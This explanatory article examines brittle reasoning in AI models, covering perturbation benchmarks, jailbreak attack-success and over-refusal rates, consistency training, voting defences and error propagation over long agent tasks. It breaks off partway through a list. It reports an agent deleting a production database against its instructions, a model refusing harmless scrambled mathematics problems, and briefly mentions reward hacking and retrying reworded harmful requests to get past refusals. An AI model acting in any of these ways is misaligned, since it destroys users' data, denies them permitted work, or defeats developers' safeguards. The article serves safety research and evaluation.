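# Brittle reasoning in AI models: what it means for safety, and which defences follow from how reasoning fails

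## What brittle reasoning is and why it bears on safety

Brittle reasoning is a weakness of AI models that work through problems in written steps. A brittle model may solve a hard problem but fail after an irrelevant change to it, or may give the same solution after a change that should have changed its answer. This matters for safety because several safety methods rely on the model's own reasoning. Developers count on that reasoning to recognise a harmful request, to apply a written rule to a case its writers never considered, and to leave a record that people can check.

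### How a reasoning model works

Given a passage, a large language model computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. Software picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer passage. This loop produces all of the model's output. A *reasoning model* is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before its final answer. The text of those steps is the *reasoning trace*, also called the chain of thought.

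In theory, writing out reasoning steps lets a model solve problems that it could not solve in a single pass. Each pass goes through a fixed number of layers to produce a token, which limits what the model can compute in that pass. A written step becomes part of the input to the next pass, so intermediate results can accumulate in the text. Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) set out the formal results in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, a long survey of open problems. In one pass, a transformer, the design behind most language models, cannot check whether a path connects two points in a network. If the number of steps may grow polynomially with the size of the problem, a transformer can express every problem that a conventional computer solves in polynomial time. They caution that training will not necessarily find an algorithm that a transformer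 could express.

The training in question is often reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reduces the method to one rule, a positive reward if the answer is correct and zero otherwise. It suits mathematics and code, where a program can do the marking. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, published a detailed recipe. The company's researchers skipped the usual stage of training on human demonstrations and had a language model produce 16 outputs for each question. A program compared each final answer with the correct one, or ran the model's code against test cases. A second reward of equal weight went to outputs that kept their reasoning between the required tags. Each output then received a score relative to its group:

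$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of output $i$. Suppose four of the 16 answers are right and all are formatted equally well. The right answers then score about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6, so the update makes the tokens in the right answers more probable and those in the wrong ones less probable. Over the course of training, accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The traces also grew much longer, although no reward was tied to length.

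That reward does not depend on the quality of the steps, so a trace in which two mistakes cancel out gets the same reward as a sound one. The researchers chose this deliberately, because they expected human patterns of reasoning to restrict what the model could discover and had found that learned judges invite reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing the task better. But safety, unlike mathematics, has no answer key that allows an exact check. For the later stages of training, *DeepSeek-R1* estimated harmlessness with a second model, trained on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe.

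### What counts as brittle

A model's reasoning shows *brittleness* when a change that should not matter greatly alters the quality of its answer, or when its answer stays the same though it should change. Researchers test for brittleness with a *perturbation*, a deliberate change to an input made to see whether the answer changes.

The first half of the definition needs a criterion for "should not matter". Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, supply one: a perturbation preserves meaning if it leaves the correct answer as it was and removes no information needed to reach it. They then separate brittleness from difficulty by splitting the variance of a model's results. Let $Y$ be 1 when the model answers a question correctly under some wording and 0 when it does not. Then

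$$\text{Var}(Y) = V_{\text{item}} + V_{\text{prompt}}$$

where $V_{\text{item}}$ is the variance between questions, once the results for each question have been averaged over its wordings, and $V_{\text{prompt}}$ is the average variance between wordings of the same question. The brittleness score is the second term as a share of the total.

Take two imaginary models, each of which sees ten questions in ten wordings. One answers five questions correctly in every wording and fails the other five in every wording. The other answers every question correctly in five wordings and wrongly in five. Both have an accuracy of 50%, and both have a total variance of 0.25. The first scores 0 for brittleness and the second scores 1. Someone who saw only the accuracy figures could not tell them apart, though one is a model with known gaps and the other is a lottery. (In practice the score is an upper bound.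 Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt once, so some of the variation may come from randomness in the model's output and not from the wording.)

The score does not measure the second half of the definition. A model that always gave the same answer would look perfectly stable under rewording, but it would be wrong whenever a change in circumstances called for a different answer. *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* (2026) reports this kind of failure in safety decisions across 12 models, and the models' ordinary accuracy did not predict how often it happened.

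Three other problems look similar from outside, and a model that answers questions for a pharmacy can illustrate all of them:

- **Brittleness.** The model calculates a child's dose correctly when the question gives the weight before the age, and wrongly when the age comes first.
- **Low ability.** The model cannot calculate doses by weight at all, and it gets them wrong in every wording.
- **Hallucination.** The model supports its dose with a clinical trial that never took place.
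- **Vulnerability to an attacker.** A customer who wants a poisonous quantity of a drug rewrites the request forty times and keeps the one version that gets an answer.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) uses "hallucination" to mean plausible falsehoods, which it treats as a special case of error. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) ties the term to an inaccurate internal picture of the world and distinguishes it from errors that can occur when the picture is accurate. The dose example belongs with these other errors, because the model is given both numbers and can evidently do the sum.

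The boundary between brittleness and attacks is less clear, and depends on who picks the change. Ordinary users vary their wording without any aim, while an attacker searches for a variation that makes the model fail, so an attacker could find any brittle spot. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures the effects of natural variation and accidental faults, but not attacks. It treats consistency, which is whether a model does the same thing when someone reruns an identical task, as a separate property. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) also distinguishes repeating a task from rephrasing it.

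### Three types of reasoning failure

*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) surveys research on where reasoning goes wrong. It defines a failure as any response that departs significantly from expected logical coherence, relevance to the context or factual correctness, which includes hallucination. It divides failures into three types.

*Fundamental failures* come from the design or training of language models and appear across many tasks. The standard example is the reversal curse, in which a model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often cannot supply "B is A". For instance, a model trained on the sentence "Marta Oduya is the mayor of Lindholm" may be unable to name the mayor of Lindholm.

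*Application-specific limitations* are failures in a domain where people expect the model to be competent, such as working out what another person believes or making moral judgements. Song and colleagues link the moral failures directly to safety. In their account, models give contradictory verdicts when a dilemma is slightly reworded, and the same inconsistency leaves them open to jailbreaks, which are prompts built to get past a model's safety training.

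*Robustness failures* are cases where performance looks adequate until someone makes a minor change, such as reordering the options in a multiple-choice question or renaming the variables in code.

The division is useful, but its categories overlap, because "fundamental" describes where a failure comes from and "robustness" describes how it shows. The survey puts both labels on cognitive biases, such as giving too much weight to whatever came first in the prompt. It attributes these biases partly to human biases in the training text and partly to the transformer's architecture, and it notes that they often return when the context shifts, even after a remedy has worked in one setting. Researchers have the fullest explanations for fundamental failures and fewer for application-specific ones. Much of the work on robustness finds failures by perturbing inputs at scale, and the common remedy is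 to add perturbed examples to the training data. This helps within a limited domain but takes a lot of computation.

### Why weak and strong reasoning both carry risk

Anwar and colleagues argue that better reasoning can make a model either safer or less safe. Their argument depends on defining an aligned system as one that is trying to behave as its developer intends. Such a system can still do harm if it lacks the ability to carry out that intention.

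The argument has two parts. The first concerns a model with good aims. In use, it will meet out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike those it was trained on. For some of these, no familiar pattern fits, so the model has to reason to find the safe action. Current models do not reason reliably in such cases, so the model will sometimes act unsafely despite its aims. The second part concerns a model with bad aims. It also needs to reason to pursue a harmful aim in an unfamiliar setting, and if it reasons robustly, it will do so competently.

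Rabanser and colleagues mention a case in which an AI assistant from the coding company Replit deleted a production database although its instructions forbade it. The report alone does not establish that reasoning was at fault, but the outcome is what the argument predicts, because the system had a rule and did not apply it.

Strong reasoning can make a misaligned model dangerous, but that is no reason to leave brittleness alone, because a brittle model can still do harm. A model that can never design a working toxin is harmless in that respect, whereas a brittle model can do it on some attempts, and harmful projects often allow more than one. If a plan succeeds three times in ten and the attempts are independent, five attempts give an 83% chance of at least one success. Safety decisions, however, all have to be right. A model that judges correctly 99 times in 100 has only a 37% chance of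 making a hundred independent decisions without a mistake. Unreliable reasoning therefore weakens a model's safeguards more than it reduces the threat.

The inference is also flawed because errors affect safety judgements as well as bad plans. Every model in *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* adapted to changed facts less well in safety scenarios than in everyday ones. Brittleness would offer some protection only if a single failed attempt exposed the model and led its operators to shut it down, since retries would then be worth little. That protection comes from the monitoring, though, and it would be unwise to count on errors happening at the right moment.

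In 2024 Anwar and colleagues left open whether these limits on reasoning are permanent or will disappear with larger models and better training. The evidence since then is mixed. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and found that accuracy had risen much faster than reliability, by which they mean a combination of consistency, robustness and how well a model's stated confidence matches its results. The newest models did break rules less often, and their confidence was better calibrated. But when models become more capable without becoming much more reliable, the danger on the second side of the argument rises, and the danger on the first falls little. Even full reliability would not be enough to make an agent safe because, as Rabanser and colleagues point out, an agent can be consistent and robust while it pursues goals its user never wanted.

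### Two error rates that belong together

Most tests of a safety defence report an attack success rate, an over-refusal rate, or both. The *attack success rate* is the share of harmful or adversarial prompts that the model complies with. The *over-refusal rate* is the share of harmless prompts that the model refuses. Lower is better for both.

Neither the attack success rate nor the over-refusal rate means much alone. A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of 0%, but its over-refusal rate of 100% makes it useless. A model that complies with everything has the opposite figures. If a model refuses a fraction $r$ of all prompts at random, its attack success rate is $1 - r$ and its over-refusal rate is $r$, so the two always add up to 100%. A developer can make the attack success rate as low as desired by raising $r$, without the model reasoning about harm at all. A fall in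 attack success is evidence of better judgement only if over-refusal stays the same or rises by less than attack success falls.

### Four questions to ask of any failure

Developers need more than a catalogue of failures to decide what to do. For each failure, they also need to know whether anyone has found its cause, whether that cause predicts new failures in cases nobody has tried yet, whether it points to a defence, and whether that defence worked when someone tested it.

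The reversal curse shows how explaining a failure can help predict where it will occur and how to fix it. Researchers attribute it to training that runs in one direction, from earlier words to later ones. If that is right, a model trained to fill gaps using the words on both sides should escape it, and Song and colleagues cite work showing that BERT, an older model trained this way, does. The explanation also suggests a remedy, which is to add reversed versions of sentences to the training data. The remaining step is to measure whether a model trained on this data can reverse facts that were not among the added sentences.

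Explanations of reasoning failures are often incomplete. For example, models that know two facts frequently fail to combine them. Prompting them to write out their steps helps, but the survey lists the root cause of this failure among those that researchers have only partly explained. Such a defence may well be worth using, but without knowing the cause, a developer can only find out by testing in which cases it will stop working.

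## Answers that change when only the wording changes

Models sometimes change their answer when a question is only reworded. This is one of the easier reasoning failures to measure, but its cause is harder to establish. Researchers have offered at least three explanations, and each supports a different defence.

### Rewording, irrelevant facts and unusual formatting

Very different changes can preserve a question's meaning in the sense that Romanou and colleagues give the term. Here is one problem, whose answer is 8 days, with three altered versions:

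| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | A clinic has 48 vaccine doses and gives 6 each day. How many days will they last? |
| Reworded | A clinic gives 6 vaccine doses a day. If it starts with 48, how many days will its supply last? |
| Irrelevant fact added | A clinic has 48 vaccine doses and 3 nurses, and gives 6 doses each day. How many days will the doses last? |
| Unusual format | The words of this problem are in reverse order: last? they will days many How day. each 6 gives and doses vaccine 48 has clinic A |

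The reworded problem gives the model nothing extra to do. When the nurses are added, the model has to leave their number out of the calculation. When the words are reversed, it has to restore the sentences before it can start. A model that easily divides 48 by 6 might still fail to restore the sentences, so a failure on an unusual format is weaker evidence of brittle reasoning than a failure on a plain rewording.

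If the problem added that 12 doses expire tonight, the answer would become 6. A model that still answered 8 would have the opposite fault of ignoring a relevant fact, which is dangerous when that fact determines which action is safe.

### What rewording costs

*Brittlebench* applies 15 kinds of change to six multiple-choice benchmarks covering general knowledge, science, logic and mathematics. Six of the changes damage words or spacing, for instance by adding typos, dropping function words or splitting words in two. Three pad the prompt with quotation marks, spaces or line breaks. Another three add material, such as a persona or an emotional appeal, so they are closer to the nurses example than to rewording. The remaining three are paraphrases written by GPT-4o.

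In March 2026 Romanou and colleagues reported losses of up to about 12%, and their revised results include larger losses. The table shows the change in accuracy, in points, averaged over the six benchmarks, when the prompt contains no worked examples.

| Model | Accuracy on original wording | Typos | Quotation marks at both ends | Free paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | −4.3 | −1.9 | +0.1 |
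| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0% | −9.3 | −0.8 | −4.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.5% | −7.5 | −4.6 | −0.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.5% | −8.5 | −16.5 | −0.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | −9.3 | −21.6 | +3.2 |

The last three are open-weight models, meaning their developers publish the parameters. They ran under different settings from the commercial models, so only comparisons within a row are reliable.

Every model in the table did worse with typos. The test is harsh, though, because by default each word has a 50% chance of being misspelled. Nearly all the questions were still answerable. A GPT-5 judge checked 2,400 questions with damaged words and found five that had lost something essential, for example because the software had split the phrase "greater than". The judge's verdicts matched human experts' 94% of the time.

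Paraphrases barely lower most models' scores, though GPT-5 is an exception. *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024), however, reports that paraphrases lowered Llama 3 70B's score more than superficial changes did. The source of the paraphrases may matter. Romanou and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o may standardise the language when it paraphrases a question, making the question easier for other models. If so, their test understates how much a real user's rewording would lower scores.

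Average losses also hide changes that cancel out. If a new wording turns 10% of answers from right to wrong and 8% from wrong to right, accuracy falls by only 2 points, although 18% of the answers have switched. The brittleness score, which is the share of variance between wordings of the same question, captures these switches. In the March results it was about half for most open-weight models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. Wording accounted for over half of the variance on two of the six benchmarks, MMLU and GPQA. Romanou and colleagues attribute this to saturation, meaning that once models know roughly the same things, much of the remaining difference between them comes from their sensitivity to wording. The score also depends on which perturbations are used, since harsher ones would raise it.

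A single perturbation changed the order of six open-weight models in 63% of cases. That figure counts a swap between two nearly equal neighbours the same as a complete reshuffle, so the rank correlations are more informative. A correlation of 1 means the order stayed the same. With six models, swapping two neighbours gives 0.94, and moving the leader to fourth place gives 0.66. The average correlation was 0.91 with extra spaces around punctuation, 0.67 with quotation marks as padding, and 0.63 with line breaks as padding. Both kinds of padding add only a few meaningless characters, yet they reordered the models about as much as moving the best one to fourth would.

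Some drops in score have little to do with reasoning. Damaging the words in the prompt cut Qwen3-32B's score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 37% to 1%, largely because the model copied stray spaces from the prompt into its code, which then would not run. But copying doesn't explain why padding the prompt cut the same model's score from 65% to 20% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

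### Whether written reasoning protects a model

Writing out the steps should help if it lets the model restore a damaged question before answering. Romanou and colleagues tested this with Claude Opus 4.5 on 83,870 questions. Step-by-step reasoning corrected the model's answer on 4.1% of the questions and introduced an error on 1.7%. It did much less to protect against perturbations, which lowered accuracy from 92.0% to 89.2% without written steps and from 93.0% to 90.6% with them. Reasoning therefore reduced the 2.8-point loss by about 0.4 points.

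They attribute this small gain to perturbations damaging the reasoning as well. GPT-5, acting as a judge, rated the traces for perturbed questions 2 to 3 points lower on a 100-point scale, and the traces it rated highly led to correct answers more often. However, the judge's prompt contained the correct answer. Although GPT-5 was told to ignore whether the model was right, it may still have marked down reasoning that was heading for the wrong option. That would produce the same correlation even if the quality of the reasoning had no effect on the answers.

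### Stranger formats and newer models

Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, moved much further from ordinary text by applying 13 transformations to the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems. One reverses the word order, another interleaves two problems letter by letter, and several write the text into a grid along a winding path. Each transformation leaves the numbers and logic unchanged, and a short program can undo it. When the text needs decoding, the prompt includes the rule in plain English.

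Of the eight models, GPT-5.4 lost 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%, while the five open-weight models lost an average of 54%. Some open-weight models solved no problems when the transformation broke words into single characters. Golikov and colleagues conclude that these models' reasoning is overfitted to standard formatting. That goes a little beyond their evidence, because the score combines decoding with solving, and a model that cannot decode the text never reaches the mathematics. A limit of 32,000 tokens also contributed to the losses. When the text ran around the edge of a rectangle, Nemotron-7B wrote 27,000 tokens on average and got no answers right.

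Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, but mostly because it refused to answer. Golikov and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that its safety filters mistook scrambled text for a jailbreak. If they are right, the model refused harmless mathematics problems because of their format alone.

Mathematical tests of this sort draw heavily on *GSM-Symbolic* (2024). Mirzadeh and colleagues turned school problems into templates, generated variants from them and also tried adding irrelevant details. New numbers change the correct answer, so a model that fails on a variant may have made an arithmetic error rather than a reasoning error. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) extends the templates to olympiad problems. Each template contains a short program that computes the correct answer for any permitted numbers. Other perturbations reword the problem or add distractions.

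Newer models still fail on some of these variants. GPT-5.2 fell from 100% to 60% on one geometry problem after rephrasing, and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 60% to 30% on another after typos were added. Štefánik and colleagues chose these cases to show that such failures exist, so the cases don't show how common they are. These large drops are compatible with the small average losses that Golikov and colleagues found in frontier models, because a model can be stable on most problems and still do much worse on a few.

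### Three explanations and what each predicts

One explanation is that language models do best on tasks and phrasings that were common in their training data, because they learn by predicting text. McCoy and colleagues made this case in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), where they found that the probability of a text strongly affected how well models could decode it. If this explanation is right, rare wording should reduce accuracy even when the problem is no harder for a person, and the rarest wordings should reduce it most.

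Several results fit the idea that models do worse on rare text. Fluent paraphrases written by GPT-4o did little harm, while heavy misspelling did a lot. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99% on the 2024 AIME problems when the text wound through a grid row by row, and 65% when it wound column by column. But rare text also breaks into unusual tokens, and Golikov and colleagues attribute some of the worst failures to this. Their benchmark cannot separate the effect of unusual tokens from that of rarity itself.

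Another possible explanation is that irrelevant text takes up part of a transformer's attention, the mechanism that sets how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. If so, the harm should grow with the amount of irrelevant text and disappear when the model is prevented from using that text. Golikov and colleagues gave models several unaltered problems in a row and scored only the last, and accuracy on it fell for every open-weight model. While the models they examined worked on a fourth problem, the middle and later layers still gave 10% to 16.5% of their attention to the first three.

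This shows that the attention was there, but not that it caused the errors. Testing that would require blocking the attention and checking whether accuracy recovers. Distraction also cannot explain the errors caused by typos, because typos add no extra content to distract the model.

The third explanation is overfitting to benchmarks. *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks* (2026) attributes losses of this kind to surface cues specific to a dataset and to test questions that leaked into training data. If so, the published wording inflates accuracy, and rewording should lower accuracy on published problems but leave it unchanged on new ones. If rarity is the cause, unusual wording should lower accuracy on both.

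In *Brittlebench*, paraphrasing reduced performance only slightly. This is evidence against a strong version of the overfitting explanation, since a model that relied on memorised wording should perform worse when the wording changes. A competition that Štefánik and colleagues are organising may provide a better test, because half of its problems are new and they plan to report results for published and unpublished problems separately.

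These failures may not have a single cause. For typos and scrambled text, the likeliest explanation is that such text is rare in training data. For long irrelevant passages, it is that they draw the model's attention away from the question. When a model fails on an ordinary, fluent paraphrase of a well-known question, overfitting to the original wording is the most plausible of the three.

### Rewriting the input

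If rare wording causes the failure, a developer can rewrite each prompt in a standard form before the model answers it. Ordinary software can strip padding using almost no compute, although it must leave the spacing alone in languages such as Python, where indentation changes what the code does. Typos and clumsy phrasing need a spelling corrector or a second language model. The second model can make mistakes, such as dropping a "not" from a safety instruction, which does more damage than a typo.

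Llama 3.1 8B's 3-point gain on paraphrased questions gives this defence some indirect support, but GPT-4o was rewriting clean questions there, which is easier than repairing damaged ones. *Robustness of Prompting* (2025) gives more direct evidence that changing the prompt can recover lost accuracy. One kind of perturbation lowered a model's accuracy from 84.3% to 58.9%, a loss of 25.4 points. A two-part prompting method reduced the loss to 10.3 points, though its advantage was smaller against another kind of perturbation.

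### Training for consistency

A developer can also train the model to give the same answer whatever surrounds the question. Irpan, Turner and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025). They took prompts that a model already handled well and added an irrelevant cue to each, either a jailbreak or a user's mistaken opinion. They then trained the model to respond to each altered prompt as it had to the original. The model's own response to the original prompt served as the target, so no one had to write example answers.

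They compared two versions. *Bias-augmented consistency training* works on the output: the model learns to produce its earlier response, token by token. *Activation consistency training* works on the activations, the numbers that the model computes internally while it reads the prompt. It minimises the average squared distance

$$\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t,l}\left\lVert h_{t,l}(\text{wrapped}) - h^{\text{init}}_{t,l}(\text{clean})\right\rVert^2$$

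where $h_{t,l}$ is the activation at token $t$ and layer $l$, $h^{\text{init}}$ comes from the model before this training, and $N$ is the number of pairs compared.

Before training anything, Irpan and colleagues checked that the activations affected the model's answers. They copied activations from clean prompts into a small model, Gemma 2 2B, as it read prompts containing a user's wrong opinion. The model then resisted the opinion 86% of the time, up from 49%. The attention explanation still lacks this kind of test.

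Training on outputs reduced jailbreaks more than training on activations did. On one set of harmful requests, it cut the attack success rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9%. Averaged over two sets of attacks, the rate was 5.7% after training on outputs and 38.1% after training on activations. But training on outputs also led to a higher over-refusal rate, 24.5% compared with 11.7%. The harmless prompts in that test were designed to resemble harmful ones, so ordinary users would meet fewer refusals. Even so, training on outputs made the model refuse substantially more of these prompts, and part of its success against attacks may simply be extra caution.

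Irpan and colleagues did not train on rewordings, so their results are evidence only about added cues. Training on outputs should transfer easily to rewordings, because the model's answer to the original question can serve as the target for a paraphrase. Training on activations looks less suitable, because it compares only the tokens that both prompts share at the end, and a thorough paraphrase may share almost none with the original. The Gemini model also ran with its reasoning switched off, so it is unclear whether the training would hold through a long reasoning trace.

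If a model answers the clean prompt unsafely, consistency training will teach it to give the same unsafe answer to other versions of the prompt, which is why Irpan and colleagues filtered their data. They also warn that a model might learn to ignore too much. For example, it could disregard an important addition to a prompt, such as the news that 12 doses expire tonight.

### Voting over paraphrases

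Voting leaves the model as it is. A program puts the same question to it in several wordings and takes the most common answer. Suppose there are five wordings, each answer has an 80% chance of being right, and the errors are independent. The chance that at least three are right is

$$0.8^5 + 5(0.8^4)(0.2) + 10(0.8^3)(0.2^2) \approx 0.94$$

Accuracy rises from 80% to 94%, with five times the computation. If all five answers share the same error whenever one is wrong, accuracy stays at 80% despite the extra computation.

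Real cases probably fall in between. Suppose one question in ten defeats the model in every wording, and the model answers each of the others correctly in eight wordings out of nine. Its accuracy on a single wording is again 80%, but the vote reaches only 89%, and adding paraphrases cannot raise it above 90%. A vote therefore helps more when errors are scattered across wordings than when they are systematic. The brittleness scores suggest that open-weight models, for which about half of the variance is between wordings, make more of the scattered errors that a vote can remove than commercial models do.

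Voting can also lower accuracy. If a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly in only 40% of wordings, a majority vote across five wordings will be right just 32% of the time.

A safety system can block a request if the model refuses any one wording of it, rather than following the majority. Suppose a model recognises a harmful request in 80% of wordings and wrongly refuses a harmless one in 5%, again with independent errors. A majority vote over five wordings lets 6% of harmful requests through and refuses about 0.1% of harmless ones. Blocking after a single refusal lets only 0.03% of harmful requests through, but refuses 23% of harmless ones. A majority vote would be better for most products. The stricter rule makes sense only where a single harmful answer could do great damage.

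### Safety tests with one wording per question

Many tests put each harmful request to a model once, in one wording. Suppose one model complies with 10% of harmful requests however anyone phrases them, and another complies with every request, but only in one wording out of ten. Both have an attack success rate of 10% on such a test. A user who tries ten random wordings of each request will still succeed with 10% of requests on the first model, but with 65% on the second.

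The benchmarks in *Brittlebench* contain no harmful requests, so its figures do not show how large this effect is for refusals. Evidence from agents, AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks, suggests that a model's score on unaltered tasks is a poor guide to its robustness. *AgentPerturb* (2026) compares ten frontier models on tasks with and without a change to the agent's interactions. Hunyuan-3-High and Qwen3.8-Max both scored 64.0 on the unaltered tasks of one benchmark, but Qwen3.8-Max's score fell almost three times as much when the interactions were changed.

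It does not follow that every test should use many wordings for every request. With $n$ requests in $k$ randomly chosen wordings each, the variance of the measured average is

$$\frac{V_{\text{item}}}{n} + \frac{V_{\text{prompt}}}{nk}$$

If a model complies half the time, and requests and wordings each account for half the variance, then spending 1,000 runs on 1,000 requests in one wording each gives a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, compared with 2.7 points for 200 requests in five wordings each. Testing more requests therefore gives a better estimate of the average, provided the wordings resemble those of real users and are not all in the tidy style of a benchmark.

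But a developer cannot learn from an average whether a persistent user will get through. A sensible design would keep the large set with one wording per request and add a smaller set with many wordings of each request. For the smaller set, the developer should report the share of requests for which at least one wording succeeded, along with the number of wordings tried, since trying more wordings can only raise that share. The developer should also apply the same changes in wording to harmless requests, because scrambled text alone may have made Claude refuse a mathematics problem.

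## Errors that carry through a chain of steps, and outside checks on them

A model can understand a question and still get it wrong because of a mistake partway through its reasoning. Each written step becomes input to the next, so one wrong step can make later steps wrong, which is called *error propagation*. In *recovery*, a later step corrects the mistake and the chain returns to a path that leads to the right answer.

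### The arithmetic of long chains

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability $p$, its errors are independent, and it never corrects them. The chance that all $t$ steps are right is $p^t$. At 99% reliability per step, a chain of 100 steps has a 37% chance of success, as with the hundred independent safety decisions considered earlier.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this formula round to find the number of steps that a model can complete with a chosen success rate $s$:

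$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

A model that is 99% reliable at each step has an even chance of completing 69 steps, while one that is 99.9% reliable has an even chance of completing 693. A gain of less than one percentage point on a test of single steps therefore lets a model complete a chain ten times longer with the same chance of success.

Recovery changes the picture even more. Let $x_t$ be the probability that the chain is on track after $t$ steps. At each step, a chain that is on track goes wrong with probability $e$, and a chain that is off track gets repaired with probability $r$:

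$$x_{t+1} = (1-e)\,x_t + r\,(1-x_t)$$

In the long run, $x$ settles at $r/(r+e)$. With a 1% error rate and a 20% chance of repair at each step, this is $0.2/0.21$, or about 95%. The chain reaches that level within about 20 steps and stays there.

The model makes errors as often in this version, and about 63% of its hundred-step chains still contain at least one, but it corrects most errors before the end. That is enough for a mathematics problem, where only the final answer counts, but not for an agent that has deleted a production database, because noticing the mistake at the next step doesn't restore the data. If every error were irreversible, the success rate would be 37% again.

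### A constant failure rate, tested on METR's time horizons

Real tasks offer a rough test of the simplest model, which assumes a constant error rate and no recovery. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, times people on a set of mostly software tasks and runs AI models on the same tasks. It then fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve to each AI model's success rate against the logarithm of the human time. An AI model's *50% time horizon* is the task length, in human time, at which its curve passes through 50%, and its 80% horizon is defined the same way.

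The philosopher Toby Ord proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that a constant failure rate might explain these curves. Each extra minute of human time would carry the same risk of failure, so success would halve with every additional $h$ minutes, where $h$ is the 50% horizon:

$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

Setting $S(t)$ to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of $0.32h$. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes (289 minutes) on METR's original task suite, so a constant failure rate predicts an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes. The measured value was 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. For 27-minute tasks, a constant failure rate predicts 94% success, but METR's curve gives 80%, or about three times as many failures.

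Ord called his evidence for a constant failure rate only suggestive, and he has since changed his mind. Hamilton (2026) thought it implausible that a two-day task is just a longer string of the same steps as a two-hour one, and reanalysed the data with a Weibull curve, $S(t) = \exp\{-(t/s)^{\kappa}\}$, where $s$ sets the time scale. The failure rate is constant if $\kappa$ is 1 and falls as the task goes on if $\kappa$ is lower. Hamilton estimated $\kappa$ at between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. Ord accepts in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that models do better than he predicted on tasks beyond their 50% horizon and worse on shorter ones.

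When AI agents fail less often as a task goes on, the reason may be that the early steps are the most dangerous. For example, an agent that misreads its instructions may fail quickly. But *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out that differences between tasks would also produce a falling failure rate. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of one hour and the other half have a half-life of 16 hours. In the first hour, 27% of attempts fail, but between the fourth and fifth hours only about 7% of the surviving attempts do, because most attempts at the tasks with the shorter half-life have already failed. The overall failure rate falls even though the rate within each task is constant. Running the same task many times can separate the two explanations because it removes differences between tasks.

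Longer tasks may also be harder at every point, not just longer. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* develops this idea by treating an attempt as a contest between the model and the task, much as chess ratings do with two players. In the simplest version, a model with a horizon of $h$ beats a task of length $t$ with probability $h/(h+t)$. Its 80% horizon would then be a quarter of its 50% horizon, or 72 minutes for Opus 4.5, which is still far above 27 minutes.

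Some of the gap may come from the measurement. METR took the 27 minutes from a fitted curve, not from the success rate on 27-minute tasks. The 50% and 80% horizons are two points on the same two-parameter curve, so they are not fully independent estimates (METR, 2026). If successes on very long tasks flatten the curve, they also pull the 80% horizon down. The original suite had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR (2026) has since raised that to 31. A separate correction by METR (2026) lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) refits the data with other curves and reports that one of them predicts success better than METR's baseline.

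These choices matter most at high reliability, where safety depends on them. A constant failure rate would give Opus 4.5 a 99% horizon of about four minutes, while a logistic curve through its two published horizons would give about seven seconds. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives no 99% horizon, because an accurate one would require many more tasks, all of them very short. So a developer can learn almost nothing about how long an agent can work with a 1% chance of failure from the 50% figure that the news usually reports.

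### Errors planted in a model's own reasoning

Time horizons measure only whether an attempt succeeded, and a successful attempt may include any number of repaired mistakes. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) measured recovery directly by damaging reasoning traces. They tested nine open-weight reasoning models on 600 mathematics, 231 science and 326 logic problems that all nine had already solved. They cut each model's own trace at one of five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through, made one of seven alterations, and had the same model continue from there eight times. A model counted as robust on a problem if at least five of the eight continuations reached the right answer.

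- **Benign alterations.** Another model writes the next step correctly, or paraphrases the whole trace up to the cut.
- **Neutral alterations.** Random characters make the last step unreadable, or a paragraph from Wikipedia replaces it.
- **Adversarial alterations.** Another model adds a wrong step or a false mathematical fact, or the opening of a trace about an unrelated topic replaces the last step.

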